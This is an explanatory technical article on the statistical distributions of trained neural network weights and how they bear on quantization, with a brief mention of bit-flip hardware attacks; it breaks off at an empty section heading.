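# Statistical distributions of neural network weights and their use in quantization and bit-level attacks

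## Weights, stored numbers and bell-shaped distributions

A neural network uses a large set of stored numbers to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it. Most of these numbers are weights, which the network multiplies by the signals passing through it. Training usually starts with small random weights and adjusts them, example by example, until the outputs suit the task.

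Individual weights in a trained network can't be predicted in advance, but a histogram of one layer's weights usually resembles a bell with its peak at zero, with more very large values than a Gaussian (or "normal") curve would have. Engineers rely on this pattern when they shrink a network to fit a phone or a camera, because they can store numbers clustered around zero in few bits. An attacker who has obtained part of a model's memory can also use this pattern to guess the rest, and it affects how much damage a single changed bit does.

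### Layers, channels and weight tensors

Convolutional networks, used mainly to process images, consist of layers. Each layer takes in a stack of two-dimensional arrays, called maps, and outputs another stack. The first layer's input maps are typically the red, green and blue values of the picture. To compute one number of an output map, a convolutional layer uses the values in a small window, often 3 by 3 positions, across all the input maps. It multiplies each value by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. The layer then slides the window along and repeats the calculation with the same weights.

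A channel, often called a filter, is the part of a layer's weights that produces one output map. The weight tensor is the array of all the layer's weights. In a layer with 64 input maps, 128 output maps and a 3-by-3 window, each channel holds 64 × 3 × 3 = 576 weights, and the weight tensor holds 128 × 576 = 73,728. The layer also has 128 biases.

The geometry hardly matters for statistical purposes. Writing each channel as a row of 576 numbers and stacking the 128 rows into a matrix turns the layer's computation at each window position into an ordinary matrix multiplication. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) uses this equivalence to handle convolutions with formulas for fully connected layers, in which every input has its own weight to every output.

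### Folding batch normalization into the weights

Modern convolutional networks commonly follow a convolution with batch normalization, a step that keeps the layer's outputs in a steady range during training. For each channel it subtracts the mean output μ, divides by the standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned factor γ and adds a learned offset β. Once training is over, all four numbers are constants. What remains is one multiplication and one addition per output, and an engineer can merge both into the layer before. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, give the formulas for a layer without a bias of its own:

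folded weight = γ · w / √(σ² + ε)

folded bias = β − γ · μ / √(σ² + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Ignoring ε, if a channel has γ = 1.2 and σ = 0.6, folding doubles each of its weights, so 0.0155 becomes 0.031. If γ were 0.3 with the same σ, folding would halve them.

*Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (2017) scales the weights before reducing their precision, because the finished device will use the scaled weights. Some hardware requires this folding because it has no normalization stage, as with the accelerator in *ShiftQAT* (2026). Folding multiplies each channel by its own factor, which preserves the shape of each channel's distribution but can change the shape of the whole tensor's. A histogram from a training checkpoint can therefore look different from one of the deployed model, so anyone studying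 weight statistics should check which weights they have.

### From a weight to a stored code

Networks commonly use 32 bits per weight during training. Quantization replaces each weight with one of a small set of allowed values, so each weight needs fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory to a quarter, and Nagel and colleagues estimate that it reduces the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16.

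In uniform quantization, neighboring allowed values are all the same distance apart. This distance is the step size, which much of the literature calls the scale. The quantizer divides the weight by the step size and rounds the result to the nearest integer. If that integer is too large for the format, the quantizer replaces it with the largest integer allowed. The resulting integer is the code. Multiplying the code by the step size gives the weight's original value or a close approximation.

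Dividing the weight 0.031 from above by a step size of 0.004 gives 7.75, which rounds to the code 8. The network then computes with 8 × 0.004 = 0.032, an error of 0.001. Rounding alone can never cause an error of more than half a step, which is 0.002 here.

Cutting off weights that fall outside the allowed range can cause much larger errors than rounding. Signed 8-bit codes run from −128 to 127, so with this step size the allowed values run from −0.512 to 0.508. A weight of 0.6 would need the code 150, but it gets 127, which leaves an error of 0.092, or 46 times the worst rounding error. A larger step size would bring that weight into range but round the others more coarsely, so the best step size depends on how many large weights there are.

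*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019), a study of how changing a few bits affects quantized networks, avoids clipping by setting the step size to the largest weight in a layer divided by the largest positive code, which is 127 for 8 bits. If the largest weight is 0.508, the step size is 0.004. The memory holds the integer codes, and all the weights in the layer share one step size.

Sharing a step size also reduces the computation needed. Every product in the layer's sum contains the same step size as a factor, so the hardware can add up integer products and apply the factor once at the end. Some designs give each channel its own step size, which fits the weights more closely. Biases normally stay in a 32-bit format.

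A quantizer can also add an integer offset, the zero-point, to its codes, which helps with data that fall mostly on one side of zero. Weights fall about equally on both sides, so they don't need the offset. Omitting it also avoids a possible slowdown, since *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* (2018) finds that handling the offset naively can cut the speed of a convolution by a factor of two to four.

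The code 8 is stored in memory as the byte 00001000. Computers store negative codes in two's complement, where the lower seven bits represent 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 as usual, but the top bit represents −128. The weight −0.031 has the code −8, and since −128 + 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 = −8, its byte is 11111000. A quicker way to get this byte is to invert every bit of 00001000, which gives 11110111, and add 1.

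| Value at step size 0.004 | Code | Stored bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.508 | 127 | 01111111 |
| 0.032 | 8 | 00001000 |
| 0.004 | 1 | 00000001 |
| 0 | 0 | 00000000 |
| −0.004 | −1 | 11111111 |
| −0.032 | −8 | 11111000 |
| −0.512 | −128 | 10000000 |

The top bit is the sign bit, which is 1 for negative codes and 0 otherwise. It outweighs the other seven bits combined, which add up to at most 127. The codes 0 and −1 are one step apart in value, but their bytes differ in all eight bits.

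### The 32-bit floating-point format

Before quantization, and afterwards for the few small arrays that stay in high precision, a weight typically occupies a 32-bit floating-point number. The format works like scientific notation in base two, and it divides the 32 bits into three fields. For 0.031 they contain the following:

| Field | Width | Stored bits | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 bit | 0 | positive |
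| Exponent | 8 bits | 01111001 | 121, which stands for 2⁻⁶ = 0.015625 |
| Fraction | 23 bits | 11111011111001110110110 | 0.984, to which the format adds 1 |

The exponent field stores the true exponent plus 127, so −6 is stored as 121. The value is the power of two multiplied by (1 + fraction), with the sign applied, which here gives 0.015625 × 1.984 = 0.031. Raising the exponent by one doubles this number, while changing the last bit of the fraction shifts it by about two billionths. Floating-point numbers are therefore closer together near zero, whereas the values of a uniform quantizer are evenly spaced.

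Hardware faults can disturb stored bits or let an outsider infer them. In the best-known case, Rowhammer, rapid access to some rows of a memory chip flips bits in adjacent rows. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused errors on an NVIDIA graphics processor that its error-correcting memory could not repair. Rakin and colleagues cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier, from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping just 13 well-chosen bits out of 93 million.

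### Four bell-shaped families

To reason about many weights at once, we replace the histogram with a probability density, which is a formula for its outline. Four families of densities come up often. All are symmetric, and the formulas below centre them on zero. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

- Gaussian: f(x) = exp(−x² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π)). The peak is rounded, and the tails fall off so fast that values beyond a few standard deviations σ hardly occur.
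- Laplace: f(x) = exp(−|x| / b) / (2b). The peak is a sharp point, and the tails fall off exponentially, much more slowly than the Gaussian's; the standard deviation is b√2.
- Student's t: f(x) = C · (1 + x² / (νc²))^(−(ν+1)/2), with C = Γ((ν+1)/2) / (c · √(πν) · Γ(ν/2)). The peak is rounded, and the tails shrink only as a power of x; c sets the width, and a smaller ν (the "degrees of freedom") makes the tails heavier.
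- Generalized Gaussian: f(x) = s · exp(−|x/a|^s) / (2a · Γ(1/s)). The exponent s governs peak and tails together: s = 2 gives the Gaussian, s = 1 the Laplace, and anything below 1 a still sharper peak with still heavier tails.

Kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. It is the fourth central moment (the average of the fourth power of each weight's distance from the mean) divided by the squared variance. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3 and a Laplace distribution 6. For Student's t, it is 3 + 6/(ν − 4) when ν is above 4, and infinite when ν is above 2 and at most 4. A generalized Gaussian with s = 0.5 has a kurtosis of 25.2. Some software subtracts 3 and reports "excess kurtosis", so it helps to check which of the two a program reports.

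Kurtosis is extremely sensitive to outliers because it uses fourth powers. Adding one weight twenty standard deviations from the mean to a thousand weights with kurtosis 3 raises the kurtosis to about 83. Rescaling all the weights by a common factor does not change it. Folding batch normalization into the weights rescales each channel separately, which can change the kurtosis of the pooled weights. For example, if two Gaussian channels have the same number of weights but one is four times as wide as the other, each has a kurtosis of 3, but together they have a kurtosis of 5.3.

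The families differ most where there are fewest weights, as a comparison at equal standard deviation brings out:

| | Gaussian | Laplace | Student's t, ν = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share within half a standard deviation of zero | 38% | 51% | 45% |
| Share beyond 3 standard deviations | 0.27% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Share beyond 5 standard deviations | 0.00006% | 0.085% | 0.13% |
| Kurtosis | 3 | 6 | 9 |

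In the layer of 73,728 weights described earlier, a Laplace distribution would put about 63 weights beyond five standard deviations, and Student's t about 98. A Gaussian would put only about one weight that far out in every two dozen such layers. These extreme weights matter in practice because the largest weight sets the step size under the no-clipping rule. Higher kurtosis does not always mean more weights at moderate distances from the mean. In the table, Student's t has higher kurtosis than the Laplace but fewer weights beyond three standard deviations.

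Early work assumed a distribution for trained weights before measurements had established which family fits best. Lin, Talathi and Annapureddy (2016), in *Fixed Point Quantization of Deep Convolutional Networks*, plotted the weights of a network they had designed for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The curves looked similar enough to a Gaussian that they assumed one throughout their analysis. They also noted that some layers looked less Gaussian and that the tails were often longer. In their experiments they tripled the measured standard deviation before choosing a step size, which is a large correction if the weights are close to Gaussian. The plots also come from one small network, so the pattern may not hold for others.

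Three claims about weights need testing on real layers. The first is that their mean is small relative to their standard deviation. The second is that most weights are small, with a large share within, say, half a standard deviation of zero. The third is that a few are large, with far more beyond five standard deviations than the 0.00006% a Gaussian would place there.

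## Fitting a distribution to a layer's weights

Testing these claims requires fitting each candidate family of distributions to the weights, comparing the fits, and checking where the best one still deviates from the data. Judging a histogram by eye, as Lin and colleagues did, isn't enough. Bellido and Fiesler (1993) raised the question of normality in *Do Backpropagation trained neural networks have normal weight distributions?* Researchers have since proposed Gaussian, Laplace, Student's t, generalized Gaussian and truncated Pareto distributions. They studied different networks, but differences in how they pooled the weights and compared the fits also explain a good part of their disagreement.

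### Preparing the weights and computing their moments

The analyst first folds batch normalization into the weights, because a quantizer works on the folded weights. The analyst can then fit one distribution to all the weights in the layer or a separate one to each channel. It makes sense to fit by layer if the quantizer uses one step size per layer, and by channel if it uses one step size per channel.

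*Statistical Analysis of Weight Discretization in Deep Learning* (Jonkus, 2026) did both for a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network has 21 weight tensors with 5,800 channels in total, counting each output of the final fully connected layer as a channel.

The next step is to compute the distribution's moments (mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis). Skewness is the third central moment divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and it is zero for a symmetric distribution. In ResNet18, every layer's mean is within 0.0038 of zero, and 20 of the 21 means are slightly negative. The absolute skewness exceeds 1 only in the first and last layers and is below 0.71 in the rest. The bell is therefore roughly symmetric and roughly centred on zero. However, whether a mean is negligible depends on its size relative to the layer's standard deviation.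 A mean of 0.0038 is trivial if the standard deviation is 0.1, but it is about a quarter of a standard deviation if the standard deviation is 0.015.

Kurtosis exceeds 3 in every layer and is highest in the early ones, so the pooled weights are not exactly Gaussian. Kurtosis alone is not enough to choose another distribution. Student's t with ν = 5 and a generalized Gaussian with s = 0.78 both have a kurtosis of 9, although the t has a rounded peak and the generalized Gaussian a sharp one.

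### Maximum likelihood

To choose parameters, and then to compare families, Jonkus uses the likelihood, which is the product of the fitted density's values at all the observed weights. Its logarithm is easier to handle:

ln L = ln f(x₁) + ln f(x₂) + … + ln f(xₙ)

The maximum-likelihood fit is the set of parameters that maximizes this sum. For a Gaussian, these are the sample's mean and standard deviation. For a Laplace distribution, the centre is the sample's median and b is the average absolute distance from it. Student's t and the generalized Gaussian usually need a numerical search.

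Large weights strongly affect the comparison between Gaussian and Laplace fits, because the Gaussian density is very small far from the centre. For a channel of 576 weights that closely follow a Gaussian, the Gaussian fit has a log-likelihood about 28 higher than the Laplace fit. Replacing a single weight with one ten standard deviations out and refitting both curves puts the Laplace fit ahead by about 6. The largest few weights are therefore worth checking before trusting a label for a whole channel.

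Jonkus finds that Student's t has the highest likelihood in 16 of ResNet18's 21 layers and the generalized Gaussian in the other five. When the distributions are compared by channel, Student's t has the highest likelihood in 4,819 channels and the generalized Gaussian in 981. Neither the Gaussian nor the Laplace distribution has the highest likelihood in any layer or channel.

### Why the Gaussian and Laplace fits could hardly win

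Those zeros would have appeared for almost any weights. The generalized Gaussian includes the Gaussian (s = 2) and the Laplace (s = 1), so its best fit is at least as good as either of theirs. Student's t approaches the Gaussian as ν grows, so it can match the Gaussian as closely as one likes. If the family is chosen by highest raw likelihood, the Gaussian and Laplace can only tie, or come first because a numerical search stopped early.

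The usual remedy is to charge for each parameter. With k parameters and n weights, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria are:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k · ln n − 2 ln L

Lower values of AIC and BIC are better. The Gaussian and Laplace distributions have two parameters here, a centre and a width, and the larger families have a third for shape. The third parameter lowers AIC only if it raises ln L by more than 1, and BIC only if it raises ln L by more than half of ln n. The table compares these thresholds with a rough gain of 0.072 per weight, which is how much a generalized Gaussian would raise ln L over a Gaussian if the weights followed a Laplace distribution.

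| Weights in the sample | Hurdle under AIC | Hurdle under BIC | Typical gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 576 | 1 | 3.2 | 42 |
| 73,728 | 1 | 5.6 | 5,300 |

The penalty for an extra parameter hardly matters for a whole layer, because with so many weights even a slight departure from the Gaussian improves the fit by far more than the penalty. Neither criterion would change the order of Student's t and the generalized Gaussian, since both have three parameters. At most, a penalty could move the Gaussian or Laplace fit to first place in a layer where it was within a few units of the best fit. Jonkus's preference for heavier tails at the layer level is therefore reasonably safe, but the kurtosis figures are better evidence for it than the count of layers each distribution fit best.

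Jonkus also trained 500 copies of a small convolutional network, each from a different random start, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each channel in the first layer has only nine weights. The generalized Gaussian still has the highest likelihood in 31.1 of the 32 channels on average. Jonkus counts this as evidence that trained weights have heavy tails, but nine weights are too few to support that. The family also includes distributions with lighter tails than a Gaussian, those with s above 2, so one would need the fitted exponents to tell whether the tails are heavy.

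The channel counts for ResNet18 do indicate, however, that most of its channels have heavier tails than a Gaussian. If every channel were exactly Gaussian, about half would by chance have slightly lighter tails than the ideal curve. In those channels, the generalized Gaussian can improve on the Gaussian but Student's t can't, so Student's t would come first in half the channels at most. It comes first in 83% of them, and in 496 of 512 in one late layer. The inference fails for a few layers with short channels. In one layer with only 64 weights per channel, Student's t comes first in 54 of 128 channels, which could also happen if the channels were Gaussian.

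Likelihoods and both criteria also treat the weights as independent draws, but they aren't independent. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) found significant correlations between weights at different positions in a 3-by-3 window in every layer of a ResNet20, with stronger correlations in later layers. The effective number of weights is therefore smaller than n, and a narrow lead in likelihood is weaker evidence than it would be if the weights were independent. In the fourth convolutional layer of Jonkus's small network, Student's t had the highest likelihood in 248 of the 500 copies and the generalized Gaussian in 252. All the copies had the same architecture and data, so which distribution fit best there depended on little more than the random start.

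### Measuring the size of the misfit

Once a sample is large enough for tests to reject every simple family of distributions, measuring the size of the misfit is more useful than testing for one. One measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap, over all values x, between the share of weights at or below x and the share predicted by the fitted distribution. The distance from a Gaussian with the same variance is about 6.2 percentage points for a Laplace distribution and about 3.8 points for Student's t with ν = 5.

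*WaterSIC* (Lifar, Savkin et al., 2026) uses this distance to check the Gaussian assumption behind its method of quantizing large language models. It fits a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution to every matrix in the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B, an openly available model. These include feed-forward matrices, which process each position in the text separately, and attention matrices, which combine information across positions. For the three feed-forward matrices and the attention value and output matrices, the distance to the Gaussian is below 1% in every layer. For each of these five types, the Gaussian is closer than the Laplace in at least 30 of the 32 layers.

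The query and key matrices, which determine how strongly one position attends to another, have slightly heavier tails. Their distances to the two curves differ by only about 0.3 points on average, and for the key matrices the Laplace distribution is closer in roughly half the layers. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B follow the same pattern. The heavy tails of ResNet18 are therefore not a general property of trained networks, and anyone moving from image classifiers to language models should fit the distribution again.

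A formal significance test can reject a Gaussian even when it describes the weights very well. For ten million weights, the usual 5% threshold for a curve fixed in advance is a distance of about 0.04%, so a matrix at 0.5% fails decisively. The threshold is also wrong when the analyst has fitted the curve to the same weights, because fitting brings the curve closer to them. It's better to report the distance instead of the p-value.

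However, the distance is insensitive to extreme weights, to which quantizers are most vulnerable. Suppose that one weight in a thousand came from a Gaussian five times as wide as the rest. The distance to the best Gaussian would be only about 0.3%, but the kurtosis would be 4.6, and in a matrix of a million weights the largest would typically lie about 17 standard deviations from zero instead of 5. Under min-max quantization, the step size would be more than three times as large. A distance below 1% therefore indicates a good fit for the bulk of a matrix but reveals very little about its extremes. Lifar and colleagues found such extremes in another model, Qwen3-8B, where a few rows of the feed-forward matrices had abnormally large weights. They set these rows to zero before quantizing because doing so barely changed the model's predictions.

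### Inspecting the tails

The tails need to be checked separately, which can be done with a quantile-quantile plot. It plots the sorted weights against the values that the fitted distribution would have at the same ranks. The points lie on a straight line if the fit is good, and bend away from it at both ends if the weights have heavier tails than the fitted distribution. Fortuin and colleagues drew such plots for a fully connected network and a small convolutional one, both trained on MNIST. The weights had clearly heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution approximated the tails reasonably well.

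Another check is to compare the number of weights the fitted curve places beyond a given magnitude with the number actually there. Jonkus's results allow one such check. The thesis derives a clipping threshold from each layer's best fit, and for 8 bits this is the magnitude beyond which the fitted curve places one weight in 512. In the second convolutional layer of ResNet18, a generalized Gaussian has the highest likelihood, and the threshold equals the largest weight, 0.375. The layer has 36,864 weights, so the curve, taken at face value, places 72 of them beyond 0.375, where there are none. The best of four fits can thus describe the tail poorly, presumably because the many weights near zero affect the likelihood more than the few that are far out.

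### Layers as mixtures of channels

Heavy tails in a layer needn't mean heavy tails in its channels. Suppose that every channel is Gaussian with mean zero, and that half of them have standard deviation 1 and the other half 3. If all have the same number of weights, the variance of the pooled weights is the average of the two variances:

(1 + 9) / 2 = 5

The fourth moment of a Gaussian is three times the fourth power of its standard deviation, so for the pool it is:

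3 × (1 + 81) / 2 = 123

The layer's kurtosis is 123 / 5² = 4.92, although every channel has a kurtosis of 3. In general, a layer of Gaussian channels has a kurtosis of three times the average of σ⁴ divided by the square of the average of σ². With two equally sized groups of channels, the kurtosis can't exceed 6, however different their widths. It can go much higher when the wide channels are rare, approaching 30 if a tenth of the channels hold nearly all the variance.

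Student's t is a reasonable choice for fitting the pooled weights in this example, and ν ≈ 7.1 matches their kurtosis. However, the fitted distribution places about 0.06% of weights beyond five standard deviations, six times as many as the mixture does.

If the weights in each channel are Gaussian and the channels' variances follow an exponential distribution, the pooled weights follow a Laplace distribution exactly. If the variances instead follow an inverse-gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail, the pooled weights follow Student's t exactly. A layer's weights can therefore fit either family well even when every channel is perfectly Gaussian.

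Some researchers find that weights follow a Gaussian distribution, and others find a Laplace one. *Rethinking the Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Network* (Huang, Shao et al., 2021), a study of methods for deleting unneeded filters, assumes that the filters of a layer are independent draws from one Gaussian-like distribution. Some layers have too few filters to test the full assumption. In ResNet164, for example, layers in the first stage have only 16. The paper therefore tests four conditions that must hold if the assumption is true: the weights of a filter look roughly Gaussian, their mean is close to zero, weights at different positions have similar variances, and the correlations between positions are small. It reports that these conditions hold widely across architectures, optimizers, starting values, datasets and tasks. These results make the assumption plausible but don't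 prove it.

Their result concerns single filters before any pooling. Folding rescales each filter separately, so even Gaussian filters of equal width can end up in a layer with heavy tails. Jonkus plots the channel ranges of one ResNet18 layer before and after folding, and they change by different amounts. Different widths can't fully explain the heavy tails in ResNet18, because Student's t often fits best within individual channels too. They may explain more of the tail in the small MNIST network. In its third convolutional layer, Student's t has the highest likelihood for the pooled weights in all 500 copies, but the generalized Gaussian has the highest likelihood in about three quarters of the individual channels.

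The evidence for the Laplace distribution comes from much coarser pooling. In *On Quantization of Image Classification Neural Networks for Compression Without Retraining*, Tonin and de Queiroz pooled the weights from all layers of each of eight image classifiers into one histogram per network. They compared each histogram with eight standard distributions, including the Laplace, Gaussian, logistic and Cauchy (Student's t with ν = 1). They measured misfit by the sum of squared differences and by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the information lost when one distribution stands in for another. On each measure, the Laplace distribution ranked first for five networks and second for the other three. This result is useful to anyone who wants a single curve for a whole file. But the spread of weights varies between layers at least as readily as between channels, so pooling layers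 would produce heavy tails even if every layer were Gaussian. The comparison also left out the generalized Gaussian and Student's t with a free ν.

Isik, Weissman and No (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Justification for Model Pruning*, also prefer the Laplace distribution to the Gaussian. Their evidence is a density plot of the pooled weights for each of four pretrained networks: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and Wide ResNet-50. They first divided each layer's weights by a norm of that layer. This removes some of the difference in scale between layers but doesn't give them all the same standard deviation, because the norm adds up magnitudes and so depends on the layer's dimensions as well as the spread of its weights. The plots are good evidence that the pooled weights aren't Gaussian, but they can't show that a typical layer, let alone a typical channel, follows a Laplace distribution.

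The two sources of heavy tails can be separated by dividing each channel's weights by that channel's standard deviation, pooling them again and recomputing the kurtosis. In the example above, the kurtosis falls from 4.92 to 3. If it stays high in a real layer, the channels themselves have heavy tails. The check needs reasonably large channels, because the sample kurtosis of n Gaussian weights averages 3(n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 2.99 for 576 weights but only 2.4 for nine. The result matters for quantization because separate step sizes per channel handle differences in width but not large weights within a channel.

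### Whether early or late layers have heavier tails

Fortuin and colleagues fitted Student's t to each layer of a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10. The fitted ν was small in the early layers, which means their weights had heavy tails. It became much larger with depth, until the weights were approximately Gaussian. Jonkus's kurtosis values for ResNet18 follow a similar pattern and are largest in the early layers.

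Jonkus's results also show that the ratio of a layer's largest weight to its fitted threshold, a rough measure of how far the extremes stretch beyond the bulk, grows with depth. This seems to point the other way, but later layers have many more weights, and a larger sample tends to have a larger maximum. The last column below gives the ratio expected if every layer followed Student's t with ν = 5. For this calculation, the largest weight is taken to be the magnitude that one weight in the layer should exceed on average.

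| Weights in each 3-by-3 layer | Ratio in ResNet18 | Ratio for Student's t, ν = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | 1.0, 2.5, 1.8, 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 147,456 | 2.3, 2.2, 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 589,824 | 3.7, 3.1, 5.1 | 4.3 |
| 2,359,296 | 5.6, 4.9, 4.2 | 5.7 |

The ratio would grow about as much as it does in ResNet18 even if the distribution's shape stayed constant, so its growth is not evidence that late layers have heavier tails. The kurtosis figures are harder to explain by layer size, because the sample kurtosis of a heavy-tailed distribution tends to rise with the number of weights, yet the smaller early layers have the higher values. Those values could still come from a few wide channels among many narrow ones, because Jonkus computed kurtosis on folded and pooled weights.

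Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023) found an exception in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*. They trained fully connected networks with two to four layers on MNIST and two similar datasets, which gave about 5,000 weight matrices. They took absolute values, divided them by the largest weight in the network, and fitted a beta distribution and truncated exponential, normal and Pareto distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. A Pareto tail, like that of Student's t, shrinks only as a power of x. The truncated Pareto had the highest likelihood more often in later layers and in deeper networks, while the truncated normal often had the highest likelihood in the first layer, especially on the two harder datasets.

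Girrbach and colleagues also compared raw likelihoods, and they state that they ignored the number of parameters. This favoured the beta distribution, which has two parameters while the other three have one each. The omission did little harm because the beta distribution still rarely ranked first.

They also report that the fitted parameters indicate less skewed magnitudes in later layers, which seems to contradict the Pareto's success there. The division by the network's largest weight could explain this. After it, the width of the fitted normal curve mostly measures how large a layer's weights are relative to that one weight, and the Pareto parameter partly does too. A layer with generally larger weights would therefore look less skewed even if its tails had the same shape. The win rates are better evidence of shape, and they suggest heavier tails in the later layers of these small networks.

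In convolutional networks, the early layers seem to have heavier tails, but the evidence comes from just two ResNets. A fairer comparison would scale every channel to the same standard deviation, draw the same number of weights from each layer and then compare the fitted values of ν.

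## Predicting when weights will depart from the usual shape

Without access to a network's weights, we can't fit a distribution to them, but we can try to predict its shape from the network's architecture and training recipe. Researchers have proposed five causes of that shape. Several rest on theorems, but these mostly describe how a single weight would vary if training were repeated many times, whereas a histogram shows many weights from one run. The two distributions match only if the weights behave like independent draws from one distribution, and the existing proofs of that cover idealized, infinitely wide networks.

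### Random starting weights

A trained layer's weights might look bell-shaped simply because they started that way and barely moved. In very wide networks, small changes to many weights can together fit the data, so no single weight has to move far. *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (2021) describes proofs that weights stay close to their starting values during training in some regimes, with caveats about the network's size and its starting distribution.

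Initial weights often aren't bell-shaped. *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks* (Hirst and Ramgoolam, 2025) notes that the standard scheme in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, draws each weight uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs. For a channel of 576 weights, the limits are ±0.042. A uniform distribution has a flat histogram and a kurtosis of 1.8. If a network started this way and its weights now form a bell shape, training must have moved them far relative to their initial spread. Adding independent Gaussian changes with the same variance as the initial weights would raise the kurtosis to 2.7.

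Hirst and Ramgoolam trained 2,000 tiny networks on MNIST, 1,000 with Gaussian initial weights and 1,000 with uniform ones. Independent Gaussian draws described the 10-by-10 weight matrices well before training and poorly afterwards. A 13-parameter Gaussian model that allows correlations between weights fitted much better. The first comparison reveals little about the shape of the histogram, because it used only averages of weights and of products of two weights. These averages can show a changed variance or a new correlation, but even uniform initial weights match the independent Gaussian model on them.

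Fine-tuning starts from an existing network's weights. *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that these weights are often far from Gaussian.

### Penalties on large weights

Many training recipes add a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Weight decay adds λ times the sum of the squared weights, and an L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of their magnitudes. In Bayesian statistics, these penalties correspond to a Gaussian and a Laplace prior, a prior being a distribution that expresses beliefs about the weights before seeing any data. The most probable weights given the data maximize:

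ln p(data | w) + ln p(w)

For a Gaussian prior with standard deviation τ, the second term is −Σw²/(2τ²) plus a constant, which is weight decay with λ = 1/(2τ²). For a Laplace prior with width b, it is −Σ|w|/b plus a constant, which is an L1 penalty with λ = 1/b.

This equivalence is exact, but it doesn't imply that trained weights follow the prior, because training searches for the most probable weights rather than drawing a random sample from the distribution. Without any data, the most probable weights under either prior are all zero, so the histogram would be a single spike.

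In a simple model of the penalties, a weight would settle at v without a penalty, and the loss around that point rises as ½c(w − v)². Weight decay moves the weight to cv/(c + 2λ). If c is the same for every weight, the histogram shrinks and keeps its shape. If c varies independently of v, some weights shrink more than others and the tails become heavier. An L1 penalty moves each weight towards zero by λ/c, or sets it to zero if it was closer than that. If the unpenalized weights are Gaussian and the shift is half a standard deviation, 38% of them become zero and the kurtosis rises to 5.5. This is close to the Laplace distribution's kurtosis of 6, although the histogram is a spike at zero with Gaussian tails.

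Fortuin and colleagues found heavy tails in networks trained without any penalty, so the prior implied by a penalty can't be the only cause. A network trained with an L1 penalty will probably have many weights at or near zero, but weight decay alone is weak evidence that the weights are Gaussian.

### High learning rates and small batches

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights using a random batch of b examples at a time. The learning rate η sets how far each update moves them. In *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu, 2020), the authors proved that this procedure can create heavy tails from data that have none. Their proof covers linear regression. With a single weight w and one example per update, with input a and target y, the rule is:

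new w = (1 − ηa²) · w + ηay

The factor in brackets usually pulls w towards zero, but an unusually large input makes its magnitude exceed 1. Several such inputs in a row can multiply w to an extreme value. The variance stays finite only if the average of the squared factor is below 1. For Gaussian inputs with variance s² this average is 1 − 2ηs² + 3η²s⁴, which reaches 1 at η = 2/(3s²). For d weights and batches of b examples, the critical learning rate is:

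η_crit = 2b / (s²(d + b + 1))

The chance of a value beyond t shrinks as t^(−α), where α is the tail index. A smaller α means heavier tails. Above the critical learning rate, α is below 2 and the variance is infinite. At a still higher rate, training diverges. Below the critical rate, the tails still follow a power law, as in Student's t distribution, whose tail index is its degrees of freedom, ν. With d = 100 and s = 1, the critical rate is about 0.02 for single examples and 0.18 for batches of ten.

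The theorem assumes that training keeps the learning rate constant and uses each example only once. For neural networks, the evidence is empirical. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues trained an 11-layer VGG, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and found that the estimated α fell as η/b rose in layers 2 to 8. In layers 1, 9 and 10 it stayed near 2, which they describe as Gaussian behaviour. But their estimator assumes a stable distribution, whose tail index can't exceed 2. Weights that followed Student's t with ν = 5 would also give a value near 2, because their sums approach a Gaussian. The measurement is therefore evidence against infinite variance in those layers, but it doesn't establish that their tails are light.

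Barsbey, Sefidgaran and colleagues (2021), in *Heavy Tails in SGD and Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, extended the argument to the weights of one network. Their fully connected and convolutional networks had heavier tails when η/b was larger, and those with heavier tails kept more of their accuracy after pruning, the removal of small weights. They also proved that the relative error from pruning becomes arbitrarily small as a network grows, provided that its weights approach independent draws from heavy-tailed distributions. They assumed this condition and left its proof to future work. Wan (2023), in *Implicit Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks Trained with Heavy-Tailed SGD*, reports a proof of compressibility for networks with one hidden layer, but it depends on adding heavy-tailed noise to every update, so it does not show that ordinary training produces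 compressible weights.

Barsbey and colleagues trained their networks without batch normalization, weight decay or momentum, and kept the learning rate constant. Many practical training recipes differ on all four points. The optimizer also matters. When Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues repeated a regression experiment with RMSProp, which adapts the size of each weight's updates, most estimates of α were around 2. Engineers can therefore use the ratio η/b to compare two plain SGD runs of the same architecture, but not to decide which distribution to assume for a given model.

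### Localized filters

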